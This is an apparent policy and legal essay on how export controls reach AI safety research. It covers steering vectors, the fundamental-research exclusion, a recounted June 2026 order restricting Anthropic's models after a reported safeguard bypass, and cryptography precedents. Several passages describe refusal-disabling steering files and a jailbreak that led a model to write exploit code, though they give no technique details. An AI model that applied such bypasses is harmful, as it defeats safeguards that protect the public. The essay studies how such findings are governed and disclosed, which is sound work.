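The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives examples of ways to make technology public without restriction, including journals that anyone can buy, open libraries, conferences open to the interested public and public websites. A public blog post therefore counts as published, as does an article in *Nature* or a set of fitted parameters, such as the lenses that Ayonrinde and Lindsey released for download.

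The exclusion also covers work that has not yet been published. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, or the organisers of open conferences, as long as she intends the work to become public if it is accepted.

The private document that Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing with a trusted circle for risky findings is not published, and it isn't a draft intended for a journal either if it is meant to stay private. A download page that makes users apply for access and promise not to share the file probably doesn't count as publication either, because the promise restricts further dissemination. These precautions give some protection against misuse, but they also bring the work under the export rules.

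### Research that its authors mean to publish

The exclusion for fundamental research applies earlier, before there is a draft. *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires that researchers ordinarily publish and broadly share results of that kind, and that those doing the work have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition is not limited to universities. BIS also counts research intended for publication even if no journal accepts it.

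Most of the exclusion's easily missed limits are in the notes to the rule. One is that the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that a company gives a university team to work with, though it may cover what the team discovers. The team could therefore be free to discuss its results with everyone in the laboratory but need a licence to show some of those people the company's technology.

Another note makes results subject to the EAR when a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them private. The wording suggests the note isn't retroactive, so conversations held while the researchers still meant to publish should remain lawful.

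Reviewing a draft before publication can also end the exclusion. The rule allows three kinds of review:

- a check that publication won't harm patent rights, if it delays the paper only temporarily;
- a sponsor's check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied;
- a federal agency's review of work by its own scientists, or the equivalent at a federally funded research centre.

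This list does not include a sponsor's power to stop a result because it is embarrassing, commercially valuable or dangerous, so company safety reviews are a legal risk. A company could argue that a review for misuse is neither proprietary nor a matter of national security, but the rule also requires researchers to be free to publish "without restriction". On the more cautious reading, a review that can block a paper suspends the exclusion. BIS restores the exclusion once the restrictions expire or are removed, so a paper that a company held for six months before releasing it would have been subject to the EAR only for those months.

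Authors may also voluntarily submit a paper for government review. The research then counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. It is less clear what they may tell foreign colleagues during the review.

Researchers can't easily get the Bureau of Industry and Security to settle such doubts. They can ask it to classify an item, but the bureau warns that they may not rely on the answer as a determination that the item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In practice, a university or company has to decide for itself whether the EAR applies.

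### The two exceptions to publication

Exceptions in the EAR let BIS keep control of some material that anyone can download. Published encryption software, for example, remains subject to the EAR unless it is object code whose matching source code is also public and meets further conditions. Encryption source code printed in a book is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is subject to it.

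The other exception covers software and technology for producing certain firearms. They stay subject to the EAR if somebody posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a complete firearm, or the frame or receiver, the part that holds a gun's working mechanism. The exception doesn't cover an article explaining how a receiver works.

A model-specific steering vector resembles a gun file in that it produces an effect when loaded into the right machine but is little use to someone who only reads it. A drafter could copy the firearms exception to keep control of "numerical parameters, posted in a form ready to load into a listed model, that disable its refusals". BIS would also need to list the parameters, because the exception alone would only keep them subject to the EAR.

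No one appears to have proposed this. It would leave the method uncontrolled, so a person abroad with an open-weight model could follow the paper and make the file. The analogy does not apply to general theory, because a paper about why jailbroken requests resemble harmless ones can't be loaded into a model. A rule against publishing such a paper would need a different justification and would face much stronger First Amendment objections.

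### The narrower military rules

The ITAR apply only if a finding concerns a defence article. A paper about refusals in Llama doesn't, but one about keeping a military drone's vision system working under attack might. Like the EAR, the ITAR exclude public information and fundamental research, but on stricter terms.

According to the ITAR rules published by Stony Brook University, the fundamental research exclusion covers only work done at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. Researchers at Anthropic or a nonprofit laboratory therefore can't use the exclusion, even if they intend to publish, and their technical data remains controlled until it is actually public. A university loses the exclusion if the government funds the work under specific access and dissemination controls, or if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication.

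The ITAR regulate help as well as information. Helping a foreign person design, develop, test, modify or use a defence article is a "defence service", which needs approval even if the help draws only on public information. If an American researcher publishes a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, foreign engineers may read it freely. But she needs the State Department's permission to help them fit it to a missile's guidance system, even if she tells them nothing that isn't in the paper. The EAR have no general rule like this, though they do restrict Americans' support for certain weapons programmes.

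### From the Corson report to NSDD-189

The American exclusion grew out of a Cold War argument about universities. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to strengthen its armed forces, so the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the National Academies panel's report, found that the Soviet Union was acquiring important technology, mostly through legal purchases, espionage and illegal trade. The panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant relying on American industry to turn new science into products faster than the Soviet Union could.

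The panel worried more about know-how, especially the "recipe" for making something. It thought people rarely pass on such knowledge well in writing, so it saw the danger in visitors who spent months working in a laboratory. This reasoning fits AI research less well than it fitted microelectronics, because a code repository is the recipe in runnable form, and a stranger may need only an afternoon and a graphics card to use it.

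The panel wanted no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- it is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it has identifiable direct military applications, or is dual-use and involves production techniques;
- transferring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States is the only source of information about it, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

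Steering research clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is debatable. There is little evidence that it meets the third, with China in place of the Soviet Union. It does not meet the fourth for methods that researchers in China already develop themselves. By the panel's standard, most published work on interpretability should be unrestricted. A file that disables the safeguards of one American company's closed model is more likely to meet the fourth condition.

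When government-funded university research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the National Academies panel still advised against controlling it through the EAR or ITAR. The panel preferred to set limits in contracts, so that researchers would know them before starting. A contract could bar citizens of named countries from participating directly and give the agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. The agency could not veto publication, but the government would keep its power to classify the work.

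President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), followed that September. It states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies are to classify it. The directive was more liberal than the panel's plan because it left no middle category of unclassified research restricted by contract.

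But the directive has an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and Congress has passed export statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the new directive, describes academics' relief and identifies a loophole in the text and its covering memorandum that could let the administration reassert control.

### What the directive is worth in 2026

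NSDD-189 is an instruction to federal agencies, and a president could withdraw it. It covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not cover a company that pays for its own interpretability team. The exclusion in the EAR is broader and has more legal force. Its present wording dates from a 2016 BIS rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and would remain in force until BIS amended it, even if a president withdrew the directive.

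Lawyers still treat the directive as the basis of American policy. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says the dual-use rules reflect it and generally permit collaboration, even with nationals of countries of concern, if researchers accept no restrictions and ordinarily publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) likewise says that federal policy generally encourages openness but limits it for classified research and some export-controlled information.

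Interpretability has nevertheless entered national security policy. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, lists "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security" as critical and emerging technologies. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, describes the list as one "used in export controls". Being on the list creates no licence requirement. The strategy directs agencies to maintain American leadership in these fields, which could mean more money for safety research. But officials choosing what to control next would find these fields already labelled critical.

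So far the government has put more pressure on universities through funding. The Pentagon ordered 30 of them to examine their ties to China, Russia and Iran by the end of August 2026 or risk losing federal money. Harvard and MIT were reportedly among them (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *What to Know About the Pentagon’s Crackdown on Universities’ Foreign Research Ties*). By October, universities were cutting foreign research ties to comply (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). A professor may therefore be legally free to discuss a steering paper with a colleague in Beijing even though her university forbids the partnership that produced it.

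Universities also have to defend the exclusion one field at a time. COGR, an association of research universities, objected in its *Comment Letter* to the idea of a deemed-export licensing policy just for quantum technology and urged BIS to preserve the exclusion. A government that wanted to restrict AI findings might also try a field-specific policy.

### Five cases

The easiest case is a university group that fits steering vectors to an open-weight model, accepts no restrictions and posts the paper, code and vectors. Under the text of the rule, all of it is outside the EAR, and so were the group's earlier discussions, including those with Chinese students. The group could still break a funder's conditions. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation moved from case-by-case approval to a full ban on working with restricted institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science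 Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

Suppose a company fits a similar vector to its own closed model and keeps it private. The vector is subject to the EAR if it counts as technology or software, and a file made for altering a particular model very probably does. Whether it needs a licence is less clear. The nearest thing to a list entry is the January 2025 rule, which the government has informally rescinded, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that Congress's audit office found that Commerce's instruction not to enforce the rule "effectively sets aside" its requirements.

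Even when fully in force, that rule covered a model's own parameters, not a separate steering vector. The vector is probably unlisted, so it could go to most countries without a licence unless BIS sent the company an is-informed letter covering it. There is a separate dispute about remote access, including whether a foreign customer who uses the steered model over the internet receives an export.

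A doctoral student who intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions may discuss the work freely with a foreign colleague, while an employee whose company has decided to keep the results private makes a deemed export by sharing them with one. Many company researchers fall between these cases because nobody has decided whether to publish. The rules depend on whether there is an intention to publish or a decision to restrict, and an undecided company has neither. A habit of publishing similar work would help the company's case, but a careful lawyer would probably tell employees to treat the results as subject to the EAR until someone decides.

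The colleague's employer can matter more than their nationality. Sending American items to an organisation on BIS's Entity List requires a licence, often even when the items are not on the Commerce Control List. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a leading Chinese engineering university, has been on the Entity List since 2020. Emailing an unpublished vector to a professor there would probably need a licence, but posting the same vector on a public website would not.

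A defence contract that lets the government forbid publication takes research out of the fundamental research exclusion for as long as that power lasts. This would apply if the Pentagon paid a university to study how drones misread images and kept the right to block the paper. BIS treats that right as a specific national security control, along with limits on foreigners' participation or access to unpublished results. Once officials clear the paper and the researchers are free to publish everything in it, the results count as fundamental research again. A clause that only mentions export law or the government's power to classify information does not remove research from the exclusion. These points are settled, at least for the EAR.

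If the drone is a defence article, the ITAR also apply, and violating them can lead to prison, as it did for the University of Tennessee professor John Roth. A less restrictive contract, with the Corson panel's 60 days for comments and no veto, probably preserves the EAR exclusion. This is an inference from BIS's example of a forbidden review, which includes a right to withhold permission. Universities also have to follow a new Pentagon memorandum on the security of fundamental research, which aims to protect department-funded work from foreign influence and theft of intellectual property. *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2026) discusses the memorandum.

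The hardest case for supporters of restraint is when researchers publish a paper but withhold one part, as Goyal and Daumé did with their steering settings. The published part is outside the EAR, but the withheld part becomes subject to them if it counts as technology or software, because the researchers chose to restrict it.

The researchers could reply that they withheld the settings for public safety, and that the definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security restrictions. This reply probably fails because the exclusion also requires an intention to publish the technology, and they don't intend to publish the settings. BIS has apparently not addressed this situation, so this is an inference. In most cases losing the exclusion would not matter, since the settings are probably unlisted, but the researchers should check before sending the file to an institution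 on the Entity List.

A staged release is legally safer if the researchers intend to publish every stage. Setting a release date for the parameters, even a distant one, is evidence of that intention. Cautious researchers are most likely to say they will release the parameters if nothing bad happens, but that is weaker evidence.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union bases its dual-use rules on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. SIPRI notes that the international standards generally exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", but that governments differ in how strictly they apply some other terms. Governments can also control unlisted technology going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo.

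The European exemption for basic research covers work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a practical aim. An American who wants to stop jailbreaks can rely on her intention to publish, but a European doing the same work has a practical aim and may not qualify. If the finding were on the control list, the European might need a licence until it was public. This reading is an inference, though in 2012 Dutch officials did make a virologist obtain an export licence before publishing research on influenza.

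Britain kept much the same lists and exemptions after leaving the EU. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so explaining a method to a foreign colleague in London or Paris usually isn't an export. Both do have narrower rules on technical help with weapons.

China has gone further in naming algorithms. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, and in 2020 it added technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis. Many observers saw this as a way to block a forced sale of TikTok. Chinese rules also sometimes exempt basic research, as did the October 2025 controls on rare-earth technology before the government suspended them. Whether the catalogue could cover a steering method probably depends more on how officials interpret it than on any settled test.

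European researchers also have to consider the EU's AI Act, which isn't an export law but treats publication differently. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the Act's exemption for scientific research may end when researchers upload a model or a working system, because the upload can count as placing it on the market. The Act can also apply to people outside Europe, so an American group that posts a steered model for anyone to download could free it from the EAR and take on duties under the AI Act with the same upload.

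## How US controls came to cover AI models, and what the June 2026 order showed

The US government has twice extended export controls to AI models themselves. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the Commerce Control List, and in June 2026 it ordered one company to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its models. Only the 2026 order changed what people could do in practice. Its immediate trigger was a finding about how to get past a model's safeguards.

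### The 2025 rule on model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each managing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take roughly nine and a half months to reach that threshold. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the control as covering only closed-weight models, so a company could take a model of any size outside the entry by releasing its weights to everyone.

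BIS (2025) wrote the entry to cover weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export controls, including fine-tuned or compressed copies. A foreign group that retrained such a model to stop it refusing requests would therefore still have held a controlled item. Companies based in listed friendly countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of countries under a US arms embargo.

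Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that its staff would not enforce it. In a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Congress's audit office, GAO, found that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed for repeal. The rule therefore remained legally in effect, though unenforced. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect. In June 2026, Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, both prematurely described the rule as already rescinded.

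BIS removed the entry for model weights from the Commerce Control List on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order invited developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not create a licensing requirement (law firm HSF Kramer, 2026).

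Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. Around 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to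 a source at the company.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main instruction, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, including deemed exports. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

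Lutnick relaxed the restriction on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

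On June 30, Lutnick announced that exports of either model no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm represented a company that sued over the order, so it had reason to stress the order's faults, but it directly quotes the passage in which Lutnick reserved this right.

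### What the government feared

Lutnick gave no reason in the June 12 letter. Officials explained the decision afterwards, mostly through the press and social media. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Another official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to the company, cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details of the problem.

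Anthropic's main reply was that the finding was minor. The bypass had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all releases.

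Anthropic did the testing itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others gave it some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report's contents justified. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

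The government's evidence is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

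The bypass can't fully explain the order. Lutnick restricted both Fable and Mythos 5, but Mythos already had fewer safeguards, so a way round Fable's revealed little about how dangerous Mythos was. Officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, and that the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions a fear of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The Amazon finding probably prompted a measure that some officials already wanted.

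### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's June 12 order was an is-informed letter. Such a letter is private, and its licence requirement applies at once, without the public comment that usually accompanies a new rule. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that they often precede broader public restrictions.

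Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement on Anthropic by itself, but the other three departments would ordinarily have reviewed any licence application.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds that Lutnick cited:

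1. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. A section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The 2018 Act also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, including public notice and consultation between agencies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process. They also asked whether public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities as Fable.

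The military-intelligence provision fits the order badly because Lutnick's restriction covered all foreign persons, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no earlier case in which that worry justified requiring a licence for every foreign person.

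It is also unclear why a model counts as "technology". Technology has to be necessary for some item, and Lutnick didn't identify an item. The legal definition does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, so it wasn't written with language models in mind.

### Whether using a model exports it

Suppose a student in Toronto asks Fable a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control: the model's weights, the answer, and access to the running model.

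The weights fit export law best because they are files that someone can copy and run elsewhere. But the student never receives them, since they stay on Anthropic's servers. Even if Commerce had resumed enforcing entry 4E091 in June, it would not have covered her.

The answer does reach the student, and might be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a controlled item. Biosecurity testers face the same problem with their transcripts. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any class of answers, and Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet generated are at most "potential" releases.

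The government's case looks weakest on access. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website after the order. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

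Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use distillation to obtain much of what makes the model valuable. It counters that object code stays outside the deemed-export rule even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic, though perhaps less than it first appears, because Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek are already distilling its models. A government lawyer could quote those warnings against it.

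Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. After it was published, LawAI's Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In the case of ordinary users, Bullock's view seems closer to what BIS had long told companies.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act and other laws. Legion also argued that the models and their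 answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from presidential sanctions.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge decided that question, whether remote access counts as a release, or whether the First Amendment limits such orders, as EFF argues it does. An order that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court because it may end before a judge can rule.

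The government still believes it can use this power. Kessler told the House committee that BIS can restrict the spread of models when a company doesn't use the voluntary process, and that AI companies now know this. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its next model to approved customers at the government's request.

### The November 2026 rule

In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent Chinese companies, among others, from renting abroad hardware that they may not import. Although its title includes "remote access", the rule concerns computing power and does not address the June dispute.

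The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A requirement also applies to anyone who later moves the chips or changes what a data centre does with them. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

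Morrison Foerster's account of the rule mentions no restriction on using a model, publishing a paper or explaining a method. The only software and technology the rule covers are those associated with the chips, and it deleted 4E091, the only list entry for AI weights. The rule could still affect some research indirectly. A Chinese company would need only one graphics card to repeat Davaripour's shutdown experiment, but a data centre operator apparently has to count all such customers together and might turn small ones away to stay under the limit.

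In November, BIS extended its controls to remote users by regulating what data centres do with chips, so it did not have to classify a customer's online session as an export. Lutnick's June order depended on treating access itself as an export.

### Reporting a flaw after June

Lutnick restricted the models but not the Amazon finding. The published terms of his order didn't stop Amazon's researchers from circulating their report, and Anthropic shared it with Moussouris. Leaving the report unrestricted made practical sense because Anthropic needed the finding to fix the model. Working from the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. If the government had controlled the report too, Anthropic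 would have needed a licence to show it to the foreign engineers working on the fix.

BIS could perhaps have tried to restrict the unpublished report with an is-informed letter, which can cover any item subject to the EAR. The report might have qualified if it met the definition of technology. BIS would have lost that option once the researchers published it.

A researcher who reports a flaw to a developer can't control what the government does with the information. The Amazon researchers told the developer, as security researchers usually do, and Amazon's chief executive took the finding to Washington. Lutnick restricted Fable three days after its release, whereas Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Researchers could well hesitate to report a flaw if they think the report may deprive thousands of defenders of their best tool. Developers might also let fewer outsiders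 test their models. A company could report a competitor's flaw to officials for commercial reasons, although Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the order.

There is no evidence yet that people are reporting fewer flaws, though these fears are reasonable. The episode also gave developers a strong reason to take reports seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would have left the models alone if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That account is disputed, but a developer that answers a report within hours is surely in a better position than one that argues about it.

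Since June, Anthropic has encouraged more reporting. It opened a programme through which security researchers can submit possible bypasses, and promised to tell the government about significant ones. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
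- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily somebody can find out about it.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. The fourth criterion matters most for publication. A technique scores low if it needs specialist knowledge and high if it is freely available online, so publishing a bypass makes it rate as more serious. If officials used the scale to decide when to act, publishing a robustness paper could make them more likely to control the model, even though the paper itself would remain uncontrolled.

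For now, this danger probably applies to only a few models. An administration official told Axios in June that no other model met the bar Mythos had set. Most of the steering results described earlier are about small open-weight models. Findings about such models are unlikely to provoke a similar order, and a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Foreign researchers and restricted models

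The British government's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Lutnick's order barred foreign testers from the model along with everyone else. While the controls lasted, they needed a licence to check whether the new classifier worked, although American officials could still check it.

Foreign safety researchers at Anthropic could not use the models they were supposed to make safe. Rozenshtein warned that even an order limited to the weights might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The June 26 exemption suggests that Commerce came to accept at least part of this argument.

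The legal objections to the order offer these employees little protection. Critics say that ordinary users receive no technology because they never see the weights. But an interpretability researcher inside the company may work directly with the weights and activations, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release. A future order that covered only the weights would be easier to defend in court and would mainly affect foreign employees who do this work. They might still be free to discuss results intended for publication, as fundamental research, but need a licence to access the model they study to produce those results.

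Researchers in that position could instead study open-weight models, which neither the 2025 rule nor the June order restricted, though these models were somewhat weaker.

Another order might also be easier to carry out. In June, American customers lost access too and had their own reasons to complain. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. If that data is reliable, the company could block only foreign users.

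## What the cryptography disputes settled and left open

No judge ruled on the June 2026 order. American courts came closest to deciding whether export law can reach research during a long dispute over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Advocates of openness often remember it as a victory for free publication, and for papers it mostly was. Researchers won some rulings on computer code and lost others, and the government changed its rules before the courts had finished.

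### A letter to the engineers

In the mid-1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography from outside government. Then in 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper intercepts everything they send.

The method works with numbers small enough to try on paper. Two people openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The other secretly picks 3, does the same calculation and sends 10. The first person then raises 10 to the 7th power, the second raises 17 to the 3rd, and both divide by 23. Each gets a remainder of 14, which is their key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees the equivalents of 17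 and 10 has no practical way of finding the key.

Diffie and Hellman used no secret material, but according to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified".

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to present more of it at a symposium. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors could be prosecuted under arms-export law, and that such "modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". He gave only a home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it was behind the letter, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research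 with National Security Implications*).

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether it was safe to speak. Schwartz thought publication was legal but, by Hellman's account, added that Stanford would defend the researchers but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. He advised against letting the students present, partly because the university might find it harder to justify paying students' legal bills. So in October 1977 the students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and nobody was prosecuted.

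By then the ideas were spreading anyway. That August, *Scientific American* had described RSA, an encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented at MIT. The three offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and about 7,000 people asked for it.

### Secrecy orders

The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Under a 1951 law, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. If he described its principles to anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no explanation of the danger, no end date and no instructions for appealing. Inventors in Seattle received another secrecy order for a cheap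 voice scrambler.

After protests and newspaper stories, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the other in October. Inman blamed middle managers for Davida's order, but he had approved the other himself because his reviewers disagreed and he preferred to err on the side of security.

These secrecy orders reached few independent inventors. The Patent Office issued 243 in the 1979 fiscal year, and 200 of them covered applications that already carried classification markings. Inman said the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had published in a journal. The law gave inventors a reason to publish first and patent later, much as a company can now remove a safety technique from EAR control by making it freely available.

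An order could also come after the research was already public. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes one issued in January 1987 against Shamir and two Israeli colleagues. They had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The Army asked for the order, apparently unaware that the three had spent the previous summer lecturing on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. The order required them to warn every American they had told about the method and to name every foreigner they had told. Computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the government rescinded the order within two days. Shamir believed the NSA had helped get it rescinded.

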